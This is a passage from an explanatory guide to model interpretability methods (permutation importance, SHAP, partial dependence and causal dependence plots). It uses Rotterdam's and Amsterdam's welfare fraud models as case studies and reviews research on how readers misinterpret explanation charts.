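| Women's average score compared with men's | 0.01 higher | Nearly 0.02 higher |
| Share of parents flagged, relative to 10% | Almost 1.7 times | 1.09 times, for parents of one child |
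| Chance of a flag without the Dutch requirement, compared with people who had passed it | Almost 2 times | More than 1.5 times, compared with passing 720 days ago |

The Pulitzer Center article reports that parents are just over twice as likely as non-parents to exceed the threshold. The figure of 1.7 is lower because it compares parents with everyone, including other parents. Both figures are correct if 17% of parents, about 8% of non-parents and 10% of people overall exceed the threshold.

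### Why the raw and isolated gaps differ

A raw gap between two groups combines the effect of the characteristic itself with the effects of everything else that differs between them. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to a woman's score and 0.05 to the score of anyone who has not passed the Dutch requirement. If 40% of women and 60% of men have not passed, the raw gap is:

0.02 + 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.60) = 0.01

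In an invented example, being a woman adds 0.02 to a person's score, but women's better results on the language test lower their average score by 0.01. These numbers reproduce the pattern the reporters found, and Lighthouse Reports suggests that one possible explanation is women's better Dutch.

For parents, the other characteristics widened the gap. Parents were more likely to have been in a relationship, for instance, and the reporters found that inputs associated with parenthood also raised the scores. But the drop from 1.7 to 1.09 may exaggerate how much of the raw gap these inputs explain, because the isolated figure of 1.09 is for one child. Many real parents have more, and a larger family may have raised the score further.

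The raw gap measures how the burden of investigation differs between real groups, and the isolated gap measures the effect of one input on the model's output. An overseer who sees only the raw figure for gender would underestimate the effect of the gender input by about half. One who sees only the isolated figure for parenthood might conclude that parents had little reason to complain, although the model flagged about 17% of them.

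Neither figure alone is enough to predict what would happen if the city deleted an input. In the worked example, deleting gender without changing the rest of the model would put women 0.01 below men.

The raw gap is also more sensitive to the choice of data. To check their results, the reporters generated artificial records that resembled the real ones but did not reproduce all the relationships between inputs. In these records, the model flagged men slightly more often than women. But when the reporters changed only gender, being female still clearly raised the score. The raw gap reversed because it depends on how gender relates to the other inputs.

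### Following single profiles

The isolated gender gap is an average, and a tree can use different questions for men and women. According to the Pulitzer Center article, being male could therefore raise some people's scores and lower others'. Parenthood alone made little difference to the average effect. Being a woman added 0.018 to the score among people with children and 0.022 among people without.

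To show what such effects could mean for one person, the reporters started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam. He ranked 16,815th out of 30,000. A higher number meant higher risk, and anyone above 27,000 was likely to be investigated. The reporters then changed his record step by step into that of "Sara", a struggling single mother.

| Change to the record | Places moved towards investigation |
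|---|---|
| Female instead of male | 4,542 |
| Two children | 2,134 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 |

These changes put Sara at about 28,700. Different changes had a similar result for "Yusef", an Arabic-speaking migrant who lived with roommates in a mostly migrant neighbourhood and whose caseworker doubted he would find work.

Many recipients had similar scores, so a small increase could move someone past thousands of others. The ranks are approximate because the reporters did not have all 30,000 people's scores and simulated them from an average and a spread that the city supplied. The number of places credited to each change also depends on the order in which the changes are made.

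Changing several characteristics at once can have a much larger effect than expected from the single-input figures. When the reporters changed every record to describe a migrant mother, more than 26% exceeded the threshold, over five times the share when they gave every record the opposite characteristics.

### How far the data support the findings

People under 27 made up about 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative sample of this size would have contained about 880 of them, but the training data contained only 52. Age was the model's most important input, and it raised scores most for the youngest recipients, the group with the least data. Their scores are therefore more doubtful than the general fall in scores with age, since the data covered older people better.

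The training data also overrepresented people with a violation on record, who made up about half of it, compared with about 21% of recipients whom the city had picked at random. Besides random checks, the city had investigated people after anonymous tips and in themed campaigns, such as checks on all the men in one postcode. If most men in the data came from random checks and most women from tips, the model could learn to associate being a woman with fraud even if women broke the rules no more often than men. The label "fraud" covered both honest mistakes and deliberate cheating.

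The city refused the reporters' request for the outcomes, so they could not find out whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often, or whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more than others. Their results show that the model scored groups differently, but not how much of the difference reflected actual violations.

Some of the edited records described people who are unlikely to exist, such as someone over 60 with a young child, and the model had to extrapolate for them. The reporters limited this problem by finding more than 130 rules that linked inputs and changing linked inputs together, so that a person recorded as a parent, for example, always had at least one child. Rerunning the tests on artificial records gave mostly similar results, but the reporters edited those records in the same way, so the rerun would not remove the problem.

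The threshold also came from the training data, where scores were generally higher than among all recipients. Nearly half of the migrant-mother records would have exceeded an estimate of the real threshold, compared with the 26% that exceeded the one from the training data.

### Near-random accuracy and an unused test

In its own evaluation, the city found the model only 50% more accurate at predicting fraud than picking people at random. If that means 50% more violations per investigation, and random checks find violations in 21% of cases, 1,000 investigations guided by the model would uncover 315 violations instead of 210, and the other 685 people investigated would have done nothing wrong.

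Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's accuracy curve for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description and the city's figure can both be true of the same model, although hers sounds harsher. Under the same assumptions, flagging the top 10% of 30,000 recipients would catch 15% of those who broke the rules and wrongly flag 8.7% of the rest. The curve Mitchell reviewed plots these two rates against each other, and this point would lie close to the diagonal that represents random selection.

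The city's code included a script to test whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were too common among those with the highest scores. The handbook for data scientists did not mention it, and the city confirmed that it had never run the script. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said that staff had run similar tests and found such imbalances. The city removed some proxies but kept using the model until 2021. Richard Moti, a senior city politician, insisted that year that there was "no bias in both the input and output". An overseer who finds a bias test in a developer's code should therefore ask for its dated results.

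### What Rotterdam did afterwards

The city's own court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had raised concerns before the reporters obtained the model. Its 2021 report, *gekleurde technologie*, warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and lead to biased results. The report also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms outperformed older methods, and that the people invited for investigation could not see what part the algorithm had played. The city accepted all six of the report's recommendations.

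Rotterdam put the model on hold in 2021, and the city's official register gives February 2022 as its end date. Some later accounts nevertheless credit the 2023 inspection with ending the model's use. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025), for example, says the city discontinued it in 2023.

In its response to the inspection, Rotterdam accepted the general findings and said it had reached similar conclusions from its own tests. It had changed its selection of inputs four times and now considered the language inputs an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It was working on a replacement but declined to give details. The city reports in *Re-examining benefit recipients*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, last changed in July 2024, that it abandoned the replacement because it could not rule out bias related to nationality or origin.

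The English version of that entry, an automatic translation, also states that the algorithm did not process information such as nationality, age or health status. But age was the most important input in the city's own ranking, and the inputs also included people's mental health history. Anyone who compared the entry with the ranking could have spotted the error about age.

In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, a report for the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, an independent committee reviewed the inputs one by one (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023). It considered age, missed appointments and type of household acceptable for selecting people. It rejected gender, postcode, low literacy, number of children and caseworkers' ratings of assertiveness. Its approval of age means that a city may use it in principle, but does not make up for having only 52 young people in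 the data.

The committee also concluded that the city could not explain a boosted-tree model to the people it selected. An honest explanation would be that some number of trees had selected a person because of their age and another number because of their household. The committee wanted cities to use simpler methods so that they could tell people they were selected because their age was within a stated range and they lived in a certain type of household. It also recommended continuing random checks, partly to monitor the other selection methods for bias.

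### Amsterdam's more careful attempt

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. It used only 15 inputs and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, the same kind of readable additive model as the one for pneumonia.

Because nationality was not an input, changing only a person's nationality could not change their score. Every isolated gap for nationality was exactly zero, but the raw gaps were large. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

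| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but by the last measure its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then retrained the model with different weights on past cases, and the share of wrong flags became almost the same for applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities.

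The improvement did not last. In a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, the retrained model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

The extra investigations probably resulted from a threshold that was too low, since more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The reporters found no simple explanation for the reversed bias. Some of it may be chance, given the size of the pilot.

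Amsterdam ended its welfare AI project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city went back to selection by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Few developers measure the process that a model is meant to replace. Without that comparison, an overseer cannot tell whether rejecting a biased model would make decisions fairer.

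Amsterdam's access arrangement may be easier to copy than Rotterdam's. The city shared its model but kept the applicants' records, ran the reporters' tests itself and returned only totals for each group. This protected privacy, but the reporters had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### Later scrutiny of other public models

Simple rules can have the same problem. The Dutch agency for student finance used a rule-based risk profile from 2012 to 2023 to help decide whose grants to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that the profile contributed to indirect discrimination, for which the government apologised in 2024. The original auditors needed figures from the national statistics office on students' countries of birth and origin to detect the discrimination.

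Independent audits of systems in use are still rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes this gap and examines five years of real decisions at a public employment agency, comparing groups at each stage of recruitment.

Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported on 5 December that the Dutch national benefits agency still uses an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit. The agency has not entered the algorithm in the public register. It uses the algorithm to offer parents help before they fall into debt, and El Aazani and colleagues would allow more inputs for this purpose than for strict checks. But national auditors warned in 2025 that agency staff who investigate abuse could read the notes from conversations with these parents.

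In October 2026, a British member of parliament asked how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected group. The government replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It gave no figures for any group, and its wording does not rule out models that help staff decide whom to refer.

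## Common misreadings and how to correct them

An accurate ranking or curve can still lead to a bad decision if someone summarizes it with a claim it does not support. The software will not catch the mistake. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) points out that these methods can produce a description that seems meaningful without indicating whether something is wrong.

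### "Account age is important, so older accounts raise the risk"

Permutation importance is the same whether higher values of a feature raise or lower the predictions. Suppose one lender's model adds 0.05 to the predicted risk for each standard deviation of account age, another lender's model subtracts 0.05, and each effect is accurate for that lender's customers. Shuffling account age raises the average squared error by 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 in both models.

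The importance score for account age does not show the direction of its effect, and Wright and colleagues note that it does not show the size either. The effect may not have a single direction, since the risk could be highest for both very new and very old accounts. The ranking shows only that the model predicts worse without the right account ages. Finding the direction requires a curve of predicted risk against account age.

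### "Missed payments rank first, so they decided this case"

Suppose a lender's model is:

risk = 0.02 + 0.10 × missed payments + 0.20 × share of credit in use

If missed payments have a variance of 0.5 among applicants and the share of credit in use has a variance of 0.06, their importance scores are 0.010 and 0.0048, so missed payments rank first. But an applicant with no missed payments who is using 95% of their credit gets a predicted risk of 0.21, and a lender with a threshold of 0.20 will refuse them. The lender can say that "across all applicants, the model relies most on missed payments", but should tell this applicant that the main reason was their use of credit.

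People also misread local explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the mistaken claim, found in published papers, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount credited to that feature. For example, if a linear model gives credit use a coefficient of 0.20, and an applicant uses 95% of their credit while the average applicant uses 40%, the SHAP value for credit use is 0.20 × (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.11. This is how much the applicant's credit use raises their predicted risk compared with average credit use. Using ten percentage points less credit would lower the predicted risk by only 0.02.

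### "Our score is lower than theirs, so our model relies on it less"

Two lenders could use the same formula and still get different importance scores. If the second lender's applicants rarely miss payments, so that the variance of missed payments is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the importance of that feature falls from 0.010 to 0.001.

Changing the error measure can reverse a ranking of features by importance, even when the model and the cases stay the same. Suppose a model predicts the prices of 100 houses exactly. Shuffling the neighbourhood column makes it wrong by £10,000 for ten houses, and shuffling floor area makes it wrong by £2,000 for all of them. Floor area matters more by average absolute error (£2,000 against £1,000), but neighbourhood matters more by average squared error (10 against 4, with errors measured in thousands of pounds before squaring).

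Different kinds of importance score can disagree completely. Molnar and colleagues trained boosted trees on 20 columns of random numbers to predict another random column. SHAP importance identified the columns the model used, while permutation importance on held-out data showed all 20 to be irrelevant, because none improved the predictions.

An overseer comparing two models should ask for the same importance score, calculated with the same error measure on the same cases. Readers can see what a comparison covers from a sentence such as "By squared error on our 2,000 held-out loans, this model relies more on missed payments than on credit use."

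### "It is statistically significant, so the model relies on it"

Some charts put a star beside each feature whose importance differs significantly from zero. If 50 useless features are tested independently at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one gets a star is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. A simple correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each feature's p-value must be below 0.1%, but this makes it easier to miss features that matter. Molnar and colleagues believe that analysts often skip such corrections. A careful developer would write "Three of the 50 features remain significant after correcting for 50 tests."

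### "The curve is flat, so the input makes no difference"

A flat curve supports only "The average prediction hardly changes with this input", because rises for some people can cancel out falls for others.

A partial dependence curve is an average, so its slope may not hold for every group. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* describes a random forest that predicts a penguin's sex from its body measurements. The overall curve shows that the model is less likely to classify heavier penguins as female. Plotting each species separately shows the same pattern for Adelie and Gentoo penguins, but weight makes little difference to the predictions for Chinstraps.

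### "The curve shoots up at high incomes, so high earners are a risk"

Suppose that 1,999 of a lender's 2,000 borrowers earn less than £80,000 and one earns £1 million. Software that spaces 20 grid points evenly from zero to £1 million will put 18 of them above £80,000. More than nine-tenths of the plot's width then depends on what the model learned from one borrower. Many packages space the points evenly by default. Molnar and colleagues recommend placing them at quantiles instead, so that most points fall where most people are.

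The steep part of the partial dependence curve above £80,000 still shows what the model would predict at those incomes, which matters if the lender plans to start serving wealthy customers. The lender could say, "The model predicts a high risk for incomes above £80,000, but we have only one borrower in that range."

### "The curve shows how the two groups differ"

A partial dependence curve changes one input and holds the others fixed, but real groups usually differ in other ways too, as the difference between Rotterdam's raw and isolated gaps showed.

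*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives an example from 398 car models sold between 1970 and 1982. The Japanese cars travelled much further per gallon than the American ones, but when the researchers changed only the recorded origin in a random forest's inputs, the predicted mileage changed by far less than that gap. American cars had engines more than twice as large on average, which probably explains much of the difference. The partial dependence plot therefore shows that changing only the recorded origin would alter the predicted mileage slightly. A reader who wants to know which country's cars used less fuel should compare the actual averages.

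### "The model does not use group, so it cannot discriminate"

Suppose group A lives mostly in district 1 and group B mostly in district 2. A model flags 30% of each group in district 1 and 10% of each group in district 2.

| | Live in district 1 | Live in district 2 | Flagged overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% |
| Group B | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14% |

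The model flags people in group A almost twice as often as others. But changing a person's group never changes the output, as with nationality in Amsterdam's model, so group has zero permutation importance, SHAP values of zero and a flat partial dependence plot. Loftus, Bynum and colleagues conclude in *Model-agnostic explanations and their limitations* that such tools usually detect only direct discrimination.

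The importance of district is a clue, but the ranking doesn't show that district separates the groups. An analyst needs data on group membership, at least for a sample, to find that out. If the groups are the same size and the analyst shuffles district among everyone, the model flags 20% of each group, so the whole gap between them comes from district.

European Union law also covers indirect discrimination. A practice that puts people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is justified by a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim. The figures of 26% and 14% are evidence of a disadvantage, but they don't establish whether the practice is justified. The developer should say, "The model does not receive group as an input, but it flags 26% of group A and 14% of group B."

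### "It ranks first, so changing it would change the outcome"

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, notes that it is tempting to assume interpretability tools also identify what decision makers should change to get better outcomes. This mistake is especially harmful because people act on it.

Zhao and Hastie use the example of a teacher who estimates how long students studied from their grades. Suppose each hour of study adds five points to a grade. Grade is the model's only input, so it gets all the importance, but giving a student five extra points would not add an hour to the time they studied. An accurate description of the result is "Grades help us estimate hours studied."

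A model can also give weight to inputs that are neither causes nor effects of the outcome. Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome and five features, then fitted a linear model. The weights were 0.33, 0.32, −0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, and the model explained 94% of the variation, although the last three features did not cause the outcome. This can happen when one feature helps the model interpret another. For example, debt collectors call after a default, but they also make more calls during a campaign, so data on campaigns can help a model discount some of the calls.

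In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), models that predicted energy gave substantial importance to a personnel variable with no causal link to it. The models were easy to read, which could have made the error more persuasive and led a manager to change staffing to save energy.

### When a partial dependence curve supports a causal claim

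Setting an input to a chosen value and recording the output is an experiment on the model. A partial dependence curve therefore does show cause and effect within the model. Zhao and Hastie asked when it also shows cause and effect in the world. They noticed that its formula matches the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 as a way to estimate causal effects from records:

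expected outcome if everyone had value v = (1/n) Σ E(outcome, given feature j = v and the other features of case i)

If the model's prediction equals the expected outcome on the right, this is partial dependence.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. Based on severity alone, doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Die with the drug | Die without it |
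|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40% | 50% |
| Mild cases | 5% | 10% |
| Patients as the doctors treated them | 33% | 18% |
| If all patients were treated the same way | 22.5% | 30% |

The third row makes the drug look harmful because most of the patients who got it were severely ill. The last row averages over all patients, half severe and half mild, and shows that the drug lowers the death rate by 7.5 percentage points. An accurate model with drug and severity as inputs would have exactly this partial dependence. If the hospital had not recorded severity, the best model would predict a death rate of 33% with the drug and 18% without it, and its partial dependence curve would also make the drug look harmful.

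Zhao and Hastie require three things for a causal reading:

1. The model predicts well, so that it is close to the real relationship.
2. Somebody knows enough about the causes at work to judge that the back-door condition holds.
3. The analyst uses suitable plots, such as partial dependence and ICE curves.

The back-door condition has two parts. First, none of the model's other inputs may be a direct or indirect effect of the feature. Second, those inputs must block every back-door path, which is a chain of causal links that connects the feature to the outcome and begins with a cause of the feature. In practice, they must account for all the common causes of the feature and the outcome, as severity does for the drug and death.

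Adding more inputs is not always safer, because an input that is a common effect of two other things can create a false link between them. Suppose a bell rings whenever at least one of two coins lands heads. The coins are unrelated, but anyone who knows that the bell rang and that the first coin landed tails can infer that the second landed heads.

Zhao and Hastie tried to interpret a partial dependence curve causally, using house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They judged that air pollution does not cause any of the other recorded characteristics, such as crime or the number of rooms. If those characteristics also block every back-door path, the curve shows the effect of pollution on prices. Predicted prices hardly changed until pollution reached a high level, and then they dropped. Zhao and Hastie did not settle whether the drop is causal or comes from a common cause missing from the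 data.

Distance from the city's employment centres fails the first part of the condition because location can affect other inputs, such as crime. Prices rose with distance in the raw data, but the model's curve fell. The researchers interpret this to mean that people will pay more to live closer in if two areas are otherwise the same. This is only the direct effect of distance, so it gives little indication of how prices would change if the other characteristics changed too.

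*A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) notes that observational data alone can neither verify nor refute the back-door condition. Zhao and Hastie say that the causal assumptions in their examples rest on their own judgement. An overseer who receives a causal claim should therefore ask for a diagram of the assumed causes and show it to someone who knows the field.

Comparing several good models helps only with the first requirement. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) draws a feature's curve for each of a set of models with nearly equal accuracy, and treats agreement as strong evidence of a stable property of the phenomenon. Agreement makes it unlikely that the curve reflects a quirk of one model. But if the hospital's records omit severity, every accurate model of its patients would make the drug look deadly. Disagreement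 is more decisive. In the car data, three algorithms produced conflicting curves for how mileage changes with acceleration, so none of the curves is good evidence of the direction.

Zhao and Hastie conclude that such plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed study. The hospital could fairly write, "If severity is the only common cause of treatment and death, the drug lowers deaths by about 7.5 percentage points."

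### Letting the other inputs respond

Partial dependence keeps the other inputs fixed, but in reality a change in one input often changes others. *Causal Dependence Plots*, by Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, proposes curves that take this into account. The analyst first writes down an explanatory causal model, a set of equations for how the inputs affect one another. The procedure is then the same as for partial dependence, except that after setting the feature to a value on the grid, the analyst uses the causal model to work out what each case's other inputs would become, and changes those too before running the predictive model.

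Their main example concerns parents' income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salaries S, in arbitrary units. Apart from some noise, F = 2P³ and S = F − P². Suppose a model has learned the salary formula exactly, and income rises from 0.5 to 1. With funding fixed, the predicted salary falls by 1² − 0.5² = 0.75. If funding responds to income, it rises from 0.25 to 2, which adds 1.75 to the predicted salary, for a net rise of 1. A school with slightly more funding than the funding formula predicts keeps that surplus as income rises.

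Partial dependence shows a fall of 0.75, while the total dependence plot, which lets every affected input change, shows a rise of 1. A policymaker considering a general rise in incomes needs the total dependence plot. Partial dependence would suit someone comparing richer and poorer families at equally funded schools.

The difference also appears in real data. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the level of one protein in human cells from the levels of other molecules, including a protein called PKA. Partial dependence, ALE and SHAP all showed the predictions falling as PKA increased. But the predictions rose when the molecules that PKA affects could change in response.

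Loftus and colleagues also prove that a partial dependence curve always shows the direct effect of a feature on the model's output. The result doesn't require Zhao and Hastie's conditions because it concerns only the output, not the real outcome. In the salary simulation, a random forest's direct curve rose even though the true direct effect of income on salary is negative.

Causal dependence plots can also show the effect of changing a characteristic that the model does not receive. In the district example, if belonging to group A rather than B causes people to live in district 1 in the stated proportions, changing everyone from B to A would raise the share flagged from 14% to 26%. If group and district are linked only through some other cause, changing group would have no effect on the output. The actual gap between the groups is 12 points in both cases, so an auditor should measure it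 first and then use a causal model to investigate its source.

The method requires a causal model, and a wrong one can produce a misleading plot. The causal model needs to cover only the feature and the inputs it affects, not the real outcome. An analyst who is unsure can draw the curves for several plausible causal models. If nobody knows whether income affects school funding, the predicted change in salary could be anywhere from −0.75 to +1, and the developer should state that the direction is uncertain. A regulator can also supply its own causal model, which is useful when a developer has no incentive to look for indirect effects.

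### A caption for a ranking or a curve

Sarpong and Commey argue that anyone who reports a ranking should also report the assumptions behind it. A caption is a good place for them because it is likely to stay with the chart when someone copies the chart into a slide or a court filing. A developer would replace the italicized words in these two templates.

For a ranking:

> This chart ranks the inputs to *credit model 3.2* by *the rise in average squared error after shuffling each column separately*, measured on *2,000 held-out loans from 2025*. The ranking does not show whether higher values raise or lower the prediction, which input decided any one person's case, or whether changing an input would change *who defaults*. An input with a score of zero may still matter through related inputs, and results may be unequal between groups even if a protected characteristic is missing from the chart.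 *Income and credit limit* are closely related, so their separate scores may be unreliable. These scores are not comparable with scores from other data, models or error measures.

For a partial dependence curve:

> This curve shows the average output of *credit model 3.2* for *2,000 borrowers* if they all had the same number of *missed payments* and their other inputs stayed the same. Only *12* of the borrowers had more than *three* missed payments, so the curve is unreliable beyond that point. It does not show how real borrowers with different numbers of *missed payments* compare, or how the output would change for any one person. A flat stretch may hide opposite effects on different borrowers that cancel out in the average. The curve also does not show what would happen to *defaults* if people *missed fewer payments*, unless *the attached causal assumptions* hold.

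## What studies of readers have found

Readers may conclude more from a chart than it supports, even when the caption states exactly what it supports. Researchers have tested this by showing people explanations and asking what follows from them. The results depend heavily on whether the questions cover what the explanation leaves out.

### What a chart says and what it leaves unsaid

Suppose a reader sees the lender's importance ranking next to the statement that older accounts lower the predicted risk. The right response is "the chart doesn't show this", even if the statement is true of the model, because a ranking doesn't indicate whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

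A test made up only of supported statements cannot detect over-reading, because a reader who agrees with everything plausible would get every answer right. On a test with ten supported statements and ten plausible but unsupported ones, the same reader would get ten right in the first group and none in the second. Their combined score of 50% would look like random guessing, even though they had made one consistent mistake.

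An online experiment with 200 participants, most without a technical background, tested separately whether people understood what an explanation showed and whether they recognized what it did not cover. It included four explanations: a description of the model's structure, a map of which inputs lead to which prediction (a decision surface), a statement of what change would alter the outcome, and feature importance. For feature importance, 68% of participants were right about what the explanation showed. Participants generally understood feature importance and the decision surface well, but they were also especially prone to misreading these two by inferring things the explanations did not cover.

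Participants' confidence was a reasonable guide to their accuracy on the information an explanation contained, but they tended to be overconfident when they misread the explanation. This is a problem for any approval process that relies on people to speak up when they are unsure, because those who have read too much into a chart may not feel unsure.

### Feeling that one understands

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they know how a familiar device works but rate their understanding lower when they have to explain it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people reading SHAP values.

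Participants in the study played private lenders on an invented lending platform. A random forest predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven inputs. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a table, with red shading on the values that raised the predicted risk and blue on those that lowered it. They could load another 16 requests or enter a borrower of their own and see the prediction. The shading gave local explanations, but participants had to work out how the model behaves in general, much as an overseer must when a vendor supplies only examples.

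The researchers recruited 40 people through a university mailing list and supervised them over video calls. Another 107, all with degrees, took part online without supervision. Everyone rated their own understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing which features matter more than others and 7 meant also knowing how much each value matters and how the values interact.

| When participants rated their understanding | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
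|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In six of the eight test questions, participants chose which of five ranges contained the model's prediction for a borrower, and in the other two they chose which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers. The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so both had learned something, but they got about two-thirds of the questions wrong. The online group's answers were further from the correct ones on average, yet its members were more confident in them.

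Having to explain the model reduced the illusion only in the supervised group, where 19 of the 40 participants lowered their rating after writing their account. Online, 27 of 107 did so, and the drop in the average was not significant. Seeing their results did change the online participants' minds, and 72 of them then lowered their rating. They ended up less sure of themselves than before they saw any explanation. Effort may account for part of the difference between the groups, since the supervised participants spent an average of 9.8 minutes exploring the table and the online participants spent 3.8.

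Some of the final drop could be an ordinary reaction to a disappointing mark. The design also can't show whether SHAP values helped, because nobody took the test before seeing them.

Six supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest where the errors came from. They scanned the colours for patterns, noticed a borrower who did not fit, and built a rule around that case. One such rule, that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, overlooked the effect of other features, such as gender. Some participants also assumed that a feature's effect must run in one direction and called the model illogical when it didn't, although a partial dependence plot might have shown them the change in direction at once.

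Chromik and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched data scientists and machine learning engineers use interpretability tools. Even these specialists took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. This result matters more for oversight than most, because an overseer's job is to find problems.

A more recent experiment includes the comparison that the lending study lacked, though with a different sort of model. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 people to predict the output of a program that classifies the sentiment of text. The researchers varied whether the program explained its outputs and how much randomness it contained. Participants also rated statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

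Explanations changed how predictable the program felt, but not how often people predicted it correctly. Randomness made people's predictions worse without making the program feel less predictable. People who found the program more predictable did predict it better, while greater trust was associated with less accurate predictions. A manager who wants to know whether reviewers understand a model would therefore do better to ask whether they could predict its output than whether they trust it. Testing their predictions would be better still.

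Making an explanation more accurate may not help readers either. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted the output of a model that classifies time series, with the help of heatmaps meant to highlight the stretch of data that mattered. The researchers deliberately shifted the highlighting so that it only partly overlapped the right stretch. Participants did little better than chance at both 55% and 70% overlap. A developer could therefore report raising a technical accuracy score from 55% to 70% when readers would see no benefit. Heatmaps are very different from importance rankings, however, and a partly wrong ranking may mislead people more or less than a partly wrong heatmap.

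### Completing a task and liking the chart

Usability studies often report much more positive results because their questions are easier. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added partial dependence plots, permutation importance and SHAP values to DashAI, a free program for building models without writing code. Ten novices and ten machine learning experts then used all three in sessions of about an hour.

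| Task | Completed successfully |
|---|---|
| Generate and analyse permutation importance | 100% |
| Generate and analyse a partial dependence plot | 90% |
| Generate and analyse SHAP values for one case | 80% |
| Compare the three | 90% |

These figures show that people could operate the software. They do not measure how often people reached correct conclusions, so they cannot be compared with the 68% for feature importance in the experiment described earlier. They are also imprecise, because with 20 participants an observed success rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 56% and 94%.

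In questionnaires, participants also rated the explanations on a five-point scale. The median rating was 5 for usefulness and accuracy and 4 for comprehension, completeness and trust. Novices tended to be more positive than experts, who wanted more detail, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The novices' high ratings for accuracy are odd, since they had no obvious way of judging it.

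Abarca and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved participants' confidence and their sense that the model was predictable. The study's design does not fully support this conclusion, because every participant saw explanations and there was no comparison group. Participants' answers to the trust questions were also not consistent enough with one another, with a reliability of 0.60 where researchers usually want at least 0.70.

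People who need an explanation for a specific task can be much harder to satisfy. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts judged several explanations against the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. The global SHAP plot did not help them understand the decision, and they considered it misleading. They wanted to know what data the developer had trained the model on, what percentage counted as high risk, and how any of it related to the customer's case. One said they "would need additional training" to interpret the plot. Another, trying to argue that a person was creditworthy, could not "build up a coherent argument solely on this explanation".

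That complaint is fair, but it mostly reflects a mismatch between the information readers want and where they look for it. Contesting one decision requires a local explanation, and the training data and the threshold belong in the documentation.

### What helps

One remedy for over-reading is to tell readers what an explanation does not cover. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) describes the usual way of doing this, a disclaimer, which might state that an explanation of one patient's diabetes risk applies only to that patient. The paper proposes going further by pairing explanations so that each supplies what the other leaves unspecified. For example, a partial dependence plot shows the direction of a feature's effect, which an importance ranking does not. The reasoning is sound, but readers can misread the second chart too. Researchers can test whether a disclaimer or a pair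 of charts works by giving readers statements that the explanations don't support and counting how many they reject.

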